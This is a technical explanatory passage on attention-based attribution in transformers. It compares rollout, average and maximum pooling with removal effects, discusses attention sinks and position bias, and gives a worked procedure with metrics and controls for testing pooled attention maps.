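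Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measured the coefficient in transformers that predict a person's age from blood measurements. Each of 72 features was one token, there was no causal mask, and the prediction came from the mean of all the final states. They trained on 12,744 people and tested on 1,594, at nine depths from 3 to 20 layers, with three training runs per depth. The middle columns of this table show the coefficient of the rollout matrix, averaged over the test set, next to $2^{-L}$:

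| Layers | Dobrushin coefficient | $2^{-L}$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 0.000054 | 0.000031 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 | 1.6 |

The coefficient fell by a factor of about 100,000 while accuracy hardly changed. The models explained 69 to 70% of the variance in age at every depth, with a typical error of about six years.

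The contraction is fast largely because of the 0.5 in the rollout formula, together with attention rows that differ little between positions. If every position in a layer had the same attention row, two rows of the rollout matrix would differ only through the path that skips every layer, which has weight $2^{-L}$. The measured values are at most twice that. Biccari and colleagues prove a matching limit for single layers, showing that with half the weight on the identity, a layer's coefficient cannot be much below a half.

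They compared the common row, the profile of scores that remains once the rows agree, in trained and randomly initialised models. They did not measure the coefficient in the untrained models. The profile was almost uniform in randomly initialised models, with a total absolute difference of 0.018 from equal scores, compared with 0.13 to 0.16 in trained models. Training therefore changes the rollout scores, but that alone doesn't make them attributions.

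A comparison with expected gradients tested whether the scores resemble attributions. Expected gradients is a method that approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients between an input and a set of reference inputs. The top six features under the two methods overlapped by 50 to 78% on average, depending on depth, compared with about 8% by chance. But the rank correlation across all 72 features was close to zero.

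Noise between training runs can't explain this, since rollout rankings from different runs correlated at about 0.65 to 0.80, and gradient rankings correlated even more strongly. Rollout seems to have found several of the most important features in this dataset and ordered the rest with no relation to their gradient scores. On a second dataset, which had 18 features generated by ChatGPT, the coefficient again fell with depth, and the full rankings agreed moderately at several depths.

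Biccari and colleagues also prove that, in the simplified case of a nearly linear model with independent inputs, a low rollout score limits how large a feature's Shapley value can be. This bound does not guarantee that a feature with a high score has a large Shapley value.

Dong and colleagues proved that the model's own states also become identical in networks built from attention alone, provided the weights are small enough. The remaining difference between states is roughly cubed at each layer, so they converge much faster than an ordinary product of matrices does. This happens because, as the states become alike, so do their queries and keys, which makes the next layer's attention rows more alike too.

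Residual connections prevent this collapse. When Dong and colleagues removed them from BERT and two related text encoders, ALBERT and XLNet, the states collapsed within a few layers, which did not happen with the connections in place. To prove that a network can avoid collapse at any depth, they use the extreme case where every value matrix is zero. Attention then moves no information between positions, so each position's final state depends only on its own input. The attention maps can still spread their weight widely, in which case rollout would give most of the score to positions with no influence.

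Some collapse occurs in the attention maps of trained language models. Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Collapses*, counted how many singular values of each map are needed to capture 90% of its variance. This number was close to one for every head in many of the deeper layers of GPT-2 models, and they found similar layers in LLaMA-3 8B. They interpret this as near-uniform averaging over the text. That interpretation is doubtful for a causal model, because at the 100-token length they used, the largest singular value of uniform causal attention captures only about half the variance. A causal map with a single dominant singular value is more likely to put its weight on the first token, as an attention sink does.

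These layers also seem to contain little useful information. Small models initialized from them did no better than models initialized with random weights. Average pooling and rollout still treat them like any other layer.

### Why the first token absorbs the score

In a causal model, the first row of every map is (1, 0, …, 0), and so is the first row of any product of maps. If all the rows of the product converge to a common row, it must be this one. In Markov chain terms, the first token is an absorbing state, because a path that reaches it can never leave. Softmax gives every permitted link a weight above zero, so a path at any other token has some chance of jumping to the first token at each step.

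*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for products of attention maps without the identity matrix. If every permitted weight is at least $\varepsilon$, the score of token $j$ is at most a constant times $(1 - (j-1)\varepsilon)^L$, which goes to zero for every token but the first as the number of layers $L$ grows. Restricting attention to a sliding window of recent tokens only slows this decay. If the first $K$ tokens can all attend to each other, as in some models with a fixed prefix, they share the score.

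Mixing in the identity matrix doesn't always stop the score from concentrating on the first token as layers are added. Herasimchyk and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions, the outcome depends on the sum of the attention weights $\lambda_l$ over all layers. If the sum stays finite, later tokens keep some of the score. If it grows without limit, as it does when every $\lambda_l$ is 0.5, the whole score goes to the first token in the limit.

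The effect is already large at ordinary depths. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the exact rollout scores for a causal model in which every token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. For a long prompt and a model of $L$ layers without the identity, the density of the score at relative position $x$ (0 for the start, 1 for the end) is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{(L-1)!} \Big( \ln \frac{1}{x} \Big)^{L-1}$$

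With one layer the density is flat, and with more it concentrates at the start of the prompt. The version with the identity is a binomial mixture of these densities, plus an additional weight of $2^{-L}$ on the last token. For 12 layers and the standard identity weight of 0.5, it places about 92% of the score on the first tenth of the prompt. Average pooling gives that tenth 10%, since the last token attends to everything equally.

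Real networks have this bias too, so not all of it is an artefact. Chowdhury measured how sensitive the final state is to each input position in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with 2,048 tokens, and found a profile that closely matched the formula. The rank correlation was 0.99, although any curve that falls steadily and jumps at the end would score well. In an untrained causal network, early tokens have more influence because more paths lead to them.

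Herasimchyk and colleagues found that influence did not collapse onto the first token in trained models. They measured influence by position in ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, using gradients averaged over many prompts of 256 tokens, and it was often highest at both ends of the prompt. They then compared these profiles with those from three versions of rollout. They measured the difference as the distance the score would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the prompt's length. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance was 0.62 without the identity, 0.60 with the identity given its standard weight of 0.5, and 0.09 with its weight measured separately for each layer.

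That measured weight is the correction they propose. With norms taken over all positions, it is

$$\lambda_l = \frac{\lVert X^{(l)} \rVert + \lVert \text{Attn}^{(l)} \rVert - \lVert X^{(l-1)} \rVert}{2 \lVert X^{(l)} \rVert}$$

where $X^{(l-1)}$ and $X^{(l)}$ are the states before and after the attention update $\text{Attn}^{(l)}$. If the update is a fifth as long as the incoming state and orthogonal to it, $\lambda_l$ is 0.11. Using 0.11 in all 12 layers of a model would reduce the mean number of attention steps from 6 to 1.3 and raise the share of one-step paths from 0.3% to 37%. The claim that deep rollout counts mostly indirect links therefore holds for the standard formula, and much of the gap between rollout and average pooling would close if attention updates were small.

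The result held when the researchers replaced gradients with the effect of blanking out each token (0.63 for the standard weight against 0.10 for the measured weights). At 2,048 tokens the measured weights still did better in every comparison, but only narrowly for some models, such as the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM (0.14 against 0.15). The study concerns average profiles, so a method could predict perfectly how influence varies with position and still fail to identify which sentence mattered in a given prompt. The researchers also did not always multiply plain attention maps. For some models they removed the effect of content, and for others they included value and output weights.

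Abnar and Zuidema's older correction for the causal mask adjusts the scores instead of the layer weights, and would remove the advantage that early tokens get from the mask alone. Chowdhury's measurement suggests that part of this advantage is genuine influence, so the corrected map may show something slightly different, namely which tokens got more attention than their position would predict.

### The same attention, different dependence

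The toy model from the previous section shows how much the missing weights matter. With c left out, a's share was 0.25 under average pooling, 0.55 under maximum pooling and 0.46 under rollout. The attention maps alone don't determine which share is right, because they don't specify what the heads add to a position's state.

We assume that each active head copies what it reads, so its value and output weights together act as the identity matrix. We also assume that the attention weights stay fixed when a token's vector is set to zero, and that the three token vectors count equally towards the answer. The final state of c is then a weighted sum of the three inputs, and the weights are the true removal effects.

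Suppose one head is active in layer 2 (the two have identical maps, so either will do) and only the second head writes in layer 1. After layer 1, b's state is $a + b$ and c's is $0.5b + 1.5c$. Layer 2 adds half of each to c, which gives

$$0.5(a + b) + 1.5(0.5b + 1.5c) = 0.5a + 1.25b + 2.25c$$

The true shares of a and b are 0.29 and 0.71. Changing which heads write changes the answer:

| Heads that write | True share of a | True share of b | Closest rule |
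|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: second head only; layer 2: one head | 0.29 | 0.71 | Average (0.25) |
| Layer 1: first head only; layer 2: one head | 0.60 | 0.40 | Maximum (0.55) |
| All heads, each at half strength | 0.46 | 0.54 | Rollout (0.46, exact) |
| All heads, each at full strength | 0.55 | 0.45 | Maximum (0.55) |
| Layer 1: second head only; layer 2: none | 0 | 1 | Average (0.25) |

Rollout is exact in the third row because both of its assumptions hold there. The heads in each layer contribute equally, and together they add as much as the residual connection carries. Doubling the strength of every head breaks the second assumption, and maximum pooling is then the most accurate rule, though largely by chance.

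All five models have the same attention maps. Any rule that uses only those maps must give all five the same scores, so it must be wrong about at least four of them. Brunner and colleagues showed that many attention maps can produce the same output. The toy model shows the converse, that one set of attention maps is compatible with many patterns of dependence.

### What remains a matter of measurement

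The argument rules out a guarantee, but a pooling method could still work well on trained models if training ties attention to what the heads write. Maximum pooling would do well if the heads with the sharpest attention also had the largest effect on the answer. Average pooling would do well if most of the useful information travelled in one step and the heads contributed about equally. Rollout also needs the heads to contribute about equally, and it needs attention updates to be about as large as the incoming states. No theorem establishes which of these conditions hold in a given model, and they may hold for one task and fail for another.

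Most of the proofs also leave out the feed-forward sublayers, which can amplify, erase or combine the information that attention brings to a position. A word such as "not" may matter only in combination with another word, and a sum over separate paths can't represent that. Another simplification is to hold attention fixed. In a real model, deleting a token redistributes its attention among the other tokens and changes the queries and keys in every later layer, so the pooled maps no longer match the model's attention after the deletion.

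## How to test a pooled map against the model

A pooling rule is worth using on a model if the input parts it scores highly are the ones whose removal changes the output. Checking this takes a model whose attention maps one can read and a few hundred inputs of the kind one cares about. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix one number as the output to explain.
2. Divide the input into parts, such as sentences.
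3. Run the model on the full input and save its attention maps. Then remove each part in turn, run the model again and record the removal effect.
4. Compute the average, maximum and rollout maps from the saved attention maps, and turn each into one score per part.
5. Compare the scores with the removal effects, and do the same for a few controls.
6. Choose a rule on one set of inputs and confirm the choice on another.

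All three maps come from the same run, so any difference between their results is due to the pooling rule. Step 3 uses most of the compute, with 4,800 runs for 300 prompts of 15 sentences. This is feasible, since Chlenski and colleagues needed two to four hours on one GPU to compute attention scores and sentence removals for four models on one benchmark.

### Fixing the output and the parts

For a question with two possible answers, log-odds are a better target than probability, which saturates near 0 and 1. If a model gives an answer a probability of 99.9% and removing a sentence halves the odds, the probability falls by about a tenth of a percentage point, but the log-odds fall by 0.69. Models may also split their probability between "true", "True" and similar tokens, so Chlenski and colleagues add up the probabilities of nine variants of each answer before taking logarithms.

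Longer answers need a different target. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) measures how much the log-probability of the model's original answer drops when part of the prompt is missing. The model doesn't write a new answer. If the original answer has several sentences, each one is a separate target, and its pooled map should use the rows from which the model predicted that sentence's tokens.

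The choice of parts also affects the result. Deleting a sentence from a passage removes evidence, but deleting the question or an instruction removes the task. Chlenski and colleagues found that deleting an instruction shifted the final state a great deal but changed the answer very little. The size of the shift in one model's final state explained 11% of the variation in the size of another model's removal effects across all parts of the prompt, and 43% across passage sentences alone. Scoring only the evidence, or at least reporting it separately, is therefore safer.

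### Ways of removing a part

The simplest method is to delete the text. This shifts every later token and can change how the tokeniser splits the words around the gap. A placeholder, such as a mask token, avoids the shift but has its own effect, as seen in the formula for LIME.

Another option is to leave the text in place and block attention to it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses this method because it keeps positions and tokens unchanged. Cohen-Wang and colleagues block attention to the chosen tokens in every layer and head. Blocking it only from the readout position would not be enough, because that position could still receive their content through other tokens that attended to them in earlier layers.

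With any of these removal methods, the model may respond to how unusual the altered input is rather than to the missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that an attribution predict the effects of removals and that the model's training included inputs with such parts missing. The paper's model, Steerling-8B, was trained to fill in masked tokens, so a mask is a normal input for it. For an ordinary chat model, deleting whole sentences is probably the least unnatural method, because the remaining text is still readable. Running the test with two removal methods provides a rough check. If the ranking of the pooling rules changes, the result depends on the removal method.

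In their survey, Sarpong and Commey describe a remedy that takes more compute, which is to delete the highest-scoring parts from every training example and train a new model. If the scores are good, accuracy should fall further than after deleting random parts. The new model was trained on inputs with such gaps, so their unfamiliarity can't explain the fall. However, it may have learned to rely on different evidence, which makes this a weaker test of the original model.

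Removing a token also redistributes attention among the others. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) calls this dynamic routing and contrasts it with fixed routing, which alters the tokens' content but keeps the attention weights from the original run. A pooled map describes those original weights, so it might do well under fixed routing and badly under dynamic routing. In that case, the map describes the original computation well but can't predict the effect of changing the text.

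### The metrics, with a worked example

Let $e_i$ be the removal effect of part $i$, positive if removing the part lowers the output, and let $s_i$ be its score under some pooling rule. Suppose a passage has four parts, A to D, with effects 2.0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The three rules give these invented scores:

| Part | Removal effect | Average | Maximum | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
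| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

**Rank correlation** compares the order of the scores with the order of the effects. If no values are tied and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of part $i$, then for $n$ parts

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Average pooling ranks the parts B, C, A, D, and maximum pooling ranks them A, D, B, C. The squared rank differences add up to 6 for both rules, so each scores 0.4. Rollout has the order exactly backwards and scores −1.

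**Top-k drop** is the fall in the output $f$ when one removes the $k$ highest-scoring parts, $T_k$, together:

$$\text{drop}_k = f(x) - f(x \setminus T_k)$$

With $k = 1$, removing the top-ranked part gives a drop of 2.0 for maximum pooling (A), 0.5 for average pooling (B) and 0 for rollout (D). Maximum and average pooling tied on rank correlation, but their drops differ by a factor of four because the errors in maximum pooling's ranking are among parts that hardly matter. Top-k drop is the better metric for someone who wants to know which sentence to check first, and rank correlation suits someone who will read the whole map.

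**The linear datamodeling score** uses random subsets of the parts. In each trial $j$, let $v_i^{(j)}$ be 1 if part $i$ stays in the input and 0 if not. Cohen-Wang and colleagues drop each part with probability one half. The metric is the rank correlation, over trials, between the model's actual output and the total score of the parts that remain:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big( \big\{ f(v^{(j)}) \big\}_j , \; \big\{ \textstyle\sum_i s_i v_i^{(j)} \big\}_j \Big)$$

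**Deletion and insertion curves** test the map's whole ranking. Deletion removes parts of the input one at a time, highest score first, and plots the model's output against the fraction removed. A good map makes the curve fall early, so a smaller area under it is better. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred input and adds parts in the same order, so a larger area is better.

For the last two metrics in the example, we assume that the effects add up, with an output of 2.6 for the full passage and 0 for an empty one. The linear datamodeling scores use all 16 subsets.

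| Scores used | Rank correlation | Top-1 drop | LDS | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| Maximum | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 1.95 |
| Rollout | −1 | 0 | 0.34 | 2.10 | 0.50 |
| Same score for every part | undefined | 0.65 | 0.76 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| The removal effects themselves | 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.10 |

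(Where every part has the same score, the top-1 drop and the areas are averages over all possible orders.)

Average pooling has a positive rank correlation, but it does worse here than an uninformative map on every metric that allows the comparison. With only four parts, a correlation of 0.4 means very little, since 9 of the 24 possible orders do at least as well. The table also shows that zero isn't the chance level for the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Rollout has the order backwards and still gets 0.34, because keeping more parts raises both the output and the total score. A positive LDS is therefore no evidence for a pooling rule until it is compared with the LDS of a map that gives every part the same score.

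For each map in the table, the deletion and insertion areas add up to 2.6. When effects are additive, this sum is the same for every map, so the two curves carry the same information. On a real model, the curves can carry different information because parts overlap or depend on each other.

Work on text often uses two metrics similar to these. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when the highest-scoring parts of the input are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those parts are kept. Another metric, infidelity, is the mean squared difference between the change in output predicted from the scores and the actual change. It requires scores in the same units as the output. Attention weights are not in those units, so one would have to fit a scaling factor first.

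Rank correlation is less reliable when most effects are close to zero, because their order is then mostly noise. Chlenski and colleagues ran the same removals repeatedly on GPT-4o, a hosted model whose outputs vary slightly between runs. The effects from two runs had an ordinary correlation of 0.95 but a rank correlation of 0.87. Open models gave identical results each time, but tiny effects can still depend on incidental details of wording. Reporting both correlations, or leaving out prompts where no part has a sizeable effect, reduces the problem.

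### Redundant evidence

If two sentences state the same fact, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both get a removal effect of zero. A map that highlights both will look wrong even though the model relies on them. If the answer instead needs two facts together, deleting either one destroys the answer, so each is assigned the whole effect.

Removing random subsets of sentences treats redundant and jointly necessary sentences more evenly than removing one sentence at a time. Suppose a fact raises the answer's log-odds by 2, and either of two sentences can supply it. If we remove each sentence half the time, the first matters only when the second is missing, so its average effect is 1. If the answer needs both sentences, the first matters only when the second is present, so its average effect is also 1. Removing one sentence at a time would give 0 in the first case and 2 in the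 second.

Any test on text that repeats itself should therefore include the linear datamodeling score. One can also fit a linear model to the random subsets, as LIME does, and use its coefficients in place of the effects of single removals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this with 32 to 256 runs per example. But a prompt with half its sentences missing looks less natural than a prompt with one missing.

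### Signs, lengths and special tokens

Because attention weights are never negative, sentences that count against the answer distort these tests. Suppose part D in the example had an effect of −1.5, so that removing it made the model more confident. The rank correlations with the signed effects would stay at 0.4 for both average and maximum pooling. If we ignored the signs, the correlation would be 1 for maximum pooling and −0.6 for average pooling. Top-k drop would also be misleading, because removing A and D together would lower the output by only 0.5, even though they are the two most influential parts.

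The remedy is to report results for signed and unsigned effects separately. In Chlenski and colleagues' comparison between models, for instance, average pooling explained almost none of the variation in signed effects but 20% of the variation in unsigned ones. Top-k tests can instead measure how far the whole output distribution moves, in whichever direction. For this, Huang and Chan use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no possible output in common.

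Sentence length can produce spurious agreement between attention scores and removal effects, because longer sentences get higher summed scores and also tend to have larger removal effects. To correct for this, Chlenski and colleagues regressed the attention scores on the logarithm of the word count and kept only the variation that length didn't explain. Within passages, length accounted for 5 to 30% of the variation in their internal measures. A cruder remedy is to divide the text into pieces of equal length.

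Special tokens, such as CLS, separators and chat-template markers, often act as attention sinks. If a sink counts as part of the first sentence, that sentence may get the top score on every prompt. Special tokens should therefore stay in the input during every removal, but their scores should not count towards any part. If the tokeniser adds no start marker, the sink may be the first ordinary word. Adding a fixed, unscored opening line keeps the sink out of the evidence.

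### Deletion tests that remove different amounts

A deletion test can seem fair and still remove more text for one map than for another. If the top sentence has 40 words under one rule and 10 under another, the first rule has an advantage. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) addresses a similar problem when comparing explanations that consist of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans. It sets a threshold for each input so that every type of explanation covers the same number of tokens. A test of pooled maps can likewise remove sentences up to a fixed number of words.

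The bias is worse in "soft" tests, which use the scores themselves as probabilities. In two tests that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, each token's vector is kept or set to zero at random. For sufficiency (Soft-NS), the chance of keeping token $i$ is its score $s_i$, and for comprehensiveness (Soft-NC) it is $1 - s_i$. If $\Delta$ is the Hellinger distance between the outputs for the original and the altered input, and $\Delta_0$ is the distance when every token is zero, then

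$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{kept}})}{\Delta_0} \qquad\qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{removed}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Huang and Chan point out that a method that assigns higher scores overall keeps more words in the first test and removes more in the second, which helps it in both. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while several gradient methods kept 18 to 21. Random scores reached a Soft-NS of 0.132, higher than the roughly 0.09 for those gradient methods. Only Huang and Chan's own method, which kept 62 words, did better.

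Pooling rules would have this problem. In the worked example, the average and rollout scores each sum to 1, so each set would keep one of the four parts on average. The maximum scores sum to 2.3, so they would keep more than twice as many.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each map and input so that the expected fraction of tokens kept equals a target $\pi$:

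$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens. Lowering the mean of the maximum scores to 0.25 requires an $\alpha$ of about 3.35, which changes the scores to 0.70, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.18. The order stays the same, but all three rules now keep the same amount on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

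After the correction, random scores came last for sufficiency on film reviews with both models tested. For comprehensiveness averaged over five datasets, random scores still slightly beat last-layer attention on one of the two models (0.779 against 0.768). In Huang and Chan's example curves, methods beat random scores only when the target was above about one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the task needs a lot of context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order. The correction makes methods comparable, but a text with zeroed word vectors is still unlike anything the model saw in training.

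### Controls

A pooled map can agree with removal effects for reasons that have nothing to do with what the model read. Five controls, scored in exactly the same way as the maps, cover the main ones:

- **Random scores**, drawn many times, give the chance level for each metric. Equal scores do the same for the linear datamodeling score.
- **Position only** scores each part by its place in the prompt, using the average removal effect at that place in a separate set of prompts.
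- **Length only** scores each part by its number of words.
- **Randomised weights** means computing the pooled maps from a copy of the model with random weights, and comparing them with the trained model's removal effects.
- **The removal effects themselves**, used as scores, show roughly how well any map could do. If they get a poor LDS, the parts interact too strongly for one score per part to work.

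Rollout in a causal model favours early tokens whatever the text, so position needs particular attention. Chlenski and colleagues use a more thorough version of the position control, which shuffles removal effects among parts with the same role and place in different prompts. Before shuffling, two models' removal effects shared 45% of their variation. When the researchers shuffled only among prompts on which the two models had given the same pair of answers, 17.5% remained. Nearly all of this came from the question, because deleting it moves both models away from the answer they gave. For passage sentences, the shared variation fell from 40% to 1.7%. Someone who included the question in such a test could mistake the 17.5% for agreement about content.

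The randomised-weights control adapts a well-known check for attribution methods. The usual version replaces the model's weights with random values and tests whether the map changes. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the model learned. Sarpong and Commey stress that passing this check is necessary but not sufficient, since a map can change completely and be wrong both times. Comparing the random model's map with the trained model's removal effects is more informative here, because it shows how much of a rule's score comes from the architecture alone.

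### Tests with a known answer

A correlation near zero can mean that the map is bad, or that the test couldn't have recognised a good one. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) distinguishes these cases with pairs of sentences for which the right answer is known in advance. The first sentence in each pair contains exactly one word from a list of positive and negative words, and the second is the same sentence without that word. If the first sentence had two such words, the remaining one would still carry the sentiment. Removing a positive word should lower the model's preference for "positive". If the removal effects don't show this, the test is faulty and its results can't be used to judge the pooling rules.

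Sarpong and Commey describe another test, in which researchers add to the training data a word that gives away the label, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. This suits pooled maps well because the model's attention works normally and the right answer comes from the model's behaviour rather than from what people find plausible.

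For images, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, built a test from grids of four pictures. An earlier version, called GridPG, shows the model a grid of four different classes and measures what share of the positive attribution for one class falls on its own cell. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution at pixel $p$, the score for cell $i$ is

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p \in \text{grid}} A^+(p)}$$

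A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25. But in GridPG every cell can influence every class. In one of Rao and colleagues' examples, two cells showed different kinds of dog, and the second dog affected the model's score for the first dog's class. A map that highlights both dogs scores below 1 even though it may be faithful to the model.

Rao and colleagues' own version, DiFull, removes this ambiguity. It passes each picture through the network separately and gives each its own classifier, so the other three cells cannot affect the output and any attribution on them is an error. Two opposite corners show the same class, which catches methods that highlight everything typical of a class whether or not the model used it. An intermediate version, DiPart, keeps the separate classifiers but lets the network process the whole grid at once, so some information can leak between neighbouring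 cells. Rao and colleagues ran these tests on two convolutional networks, with 2,000 maps per method and only pictures the network had classified with at least 99% confidence.

DiFull doesn't work for attention pooling without changes. If a transformer processes each picture separately, no attention passes between cells, so all three pooling rules automatically get a perfect score. DiPart has the opposite problem because attention in an image transformer reaches every patch, so every cell can influence every classifier.

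A stricter test would set all the values to zero, the extreme case in Dong and colleagues' proof, so that attention moves no information. Any score on a position other than the readout position is then an error, and all three rules fail by construction. Zeroing the values in only some heads gives a graded test of how much a rule's map relies on heads that contribute nothing.

### Choosing a rule and confirming the choice

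Three pooling rules, several identity weights for rollout, and the choice between summing and averaging over tokens can easily produce twenty candidate methods. The one that scores best on a small sample will look better than it is. One should therefore choose the method on one set of prompts and measure its performance on a separate set.

The metric also needs to be chosen before the test, because someone who chose it afterwards could make almost any pooling rule win. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that popular faithfulness metrics agree only weakly with each other, and that one metric often ranks last the method that another ranks first.

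On the second set, the comparison should be paired. For each prompt, one subtracts the old rule's score from the new rule's score, which cancels out differences in difficulty between prompts. To get a 95% confidence interval, one draws as many prompts as the set contains, at random with replacement, and averages their differences. One repeats this 1,000 times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the averages. One must draw whole prompts, as Chlenski and colleagues do, because sentences from the same prompt aren't independent, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow.

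If the difference in top-1 drop has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, 400 prompts give an interval of about ±0.1, which is narrow enough to detect an advantage of 0.3 but not one of 0.05. The same paired comparison should also be run against the best control, since a pooling rule can beat the other two and still do no better than a control such as sentence length.

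## What each rule highlights in observed attention

A few attention patterns recur in trained transformers. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token or a separator, some attend to a neighbouring token, and a few pick out one kind of content. Many upper layers hardly distinguish between tokens. In image models, patches of plain background can receive large weights. Each pooling rule emphasises some of these patterns and hides others, so one can predict much of a pooled map without reading the text. Observing attention can therefore show which inputs a rule favours, but not whether the output depends on them.

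### Attention sinks

In older text encoders such as BERT, the sinks were CLS and SEP. In language models, the sink is usually the first token. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that this token often has the largest weight in 98% of heads. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that it received 52% of all attention on web text.

Larger models tend to have stronger sinks. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B went to the beginning-of-text token. The share of heads that gave this token an average weight above 0.8 was 46% in the 8B version, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) measured a first-token share of only 6% in a model with 124 million parameters. Barbero and colleagues also found that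 small models trained on contexts of 128 tokens formed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer contexts formed many more.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Wang and colleagues measured how much attention the sink gets in a model with 15 billion parameters, and the average was 46.7%. If a sink gets that share in a prompt of 500 tokens, average pooling leaves about 0.1% for each of the other tokens, and a colour scale that includes the sink makes the rest of the map look blank. Maximum pooling gives the sink a score near 1, but a word that gets 0.9 from a single head is still visible beside it, because the scores don't have to add up to 1.

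Rollout is the most affected, because weight that reaches the first token of a causal model never leaves. If every other row in every layer gives the first token a share $a$, its rollout score after $L$ layers is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{a}{2}\right)^L$$

With 32 layers and 46.7% of each layer's attention on the first token, rollout gives that token 99.98% of the total weight. One can still drop the first token and rescale the rest, but the other 0.02% comes only from paths that avoided it. These paths take about 11 attention steps on average, compared with 16 for all paths, so dropping the first token also changes which paths rollout counts.

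A sink also carries useful information about the head. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) starts from the observation that a sink's value vector is close to zero. If $s$ is the sink, the head's output at position $i$ is then approximately

$$o_i \approx (1 - A_{is}) \sum_{j \neq s} \tilde{A}_{ij} v_j, \qquad \tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{is}}$$

The factor $1 - A_{is}$ is the attention a head gives to tokens other than the sink, and average pooling without the sink weights the head by it. A head that gives the sink 0.95 has only 0.05 left for the other tokens, so it counts a nineteenth as much as a head that gives the sink 0.05. This is desirable because the first head writes almost nothing. This weighting is easy to lose by accident, because dropping the sink and rescaling each head's row to sum to 1 before pooling gives idle heads the same weight as active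 ones. The rescaling should come after pooling.

How well this works depends on how small the value vector is. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* reports a relative length of 0.42 for the value vector at the first position in the 124-million-parameter model, so the sink still contributed substantially to the attention output.

Excluding the first token doesn't always remove every sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined long reasoning texts from models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and found other sinks that emerged in the middle layers. In one example, they were at tokens 1,120 and 2,768. Maximum pooling would mark such a token even if it acted as a sink in only a few layers. The hidden vectors of these sinks were at least ten times as long as those of ordinary tokens, which makes them easy to find and exclude.

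### Local patterns in BERT

Another common pattern is a diagonal in the attention map, where each token attends to itself or its neighbours. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, asked whether such local patterns also describe which input words affect a head's output. They ran BERT on 1,800 examples of at most 64 tokens and measured how sensitive each head's output was to the vectors entering its layer and to the original input tokens.

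Attention weights describe a head's immediate inputs well, correlating above 0.85 with the first measure for 90% of heads. They match the original tokens much less closely. After four layers the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below 0.25.

Heads in early layers attended mostly to preceding tokens, and heads in later layers mostly to following ones. Measured against the original input, these tendencies nearly cancelled, and above the fourth layer the heads drew about equally on preceding and following tokens. Rollout should reproduce some of this balance because it follows a step forward in an upper layer with a step back in a lower one. Average pooling would instead show the two local preferences side by side.

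When only the readout row is used, a head that always attends to the previous token gives a maximum-pooling score near 1 to the token just before the readout position, which in a chat prompt is usually part of the template. If every head in a 12-layer model behaved this way, average and maximum pooling would both score the previous token highest, whereas rollout would peak six tokens back, with 23% of the score there. The effect is weaker in real models because they mix such heads with many others.

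Template tokens can nevertheless matter as relays. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the main object in an image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image information went to the final colon of the prompt and the role marker just before it, with hardly any going to the question. When only these tokens could receive image information, the model kept 97.7% of the answer's score, relative to a version reduced to its most important heads. Average and maximum pooling of the colon's row leave out the image information that reached the colon through the role marker. Rollout includes that route, but nobody has checked the weight it assigns.

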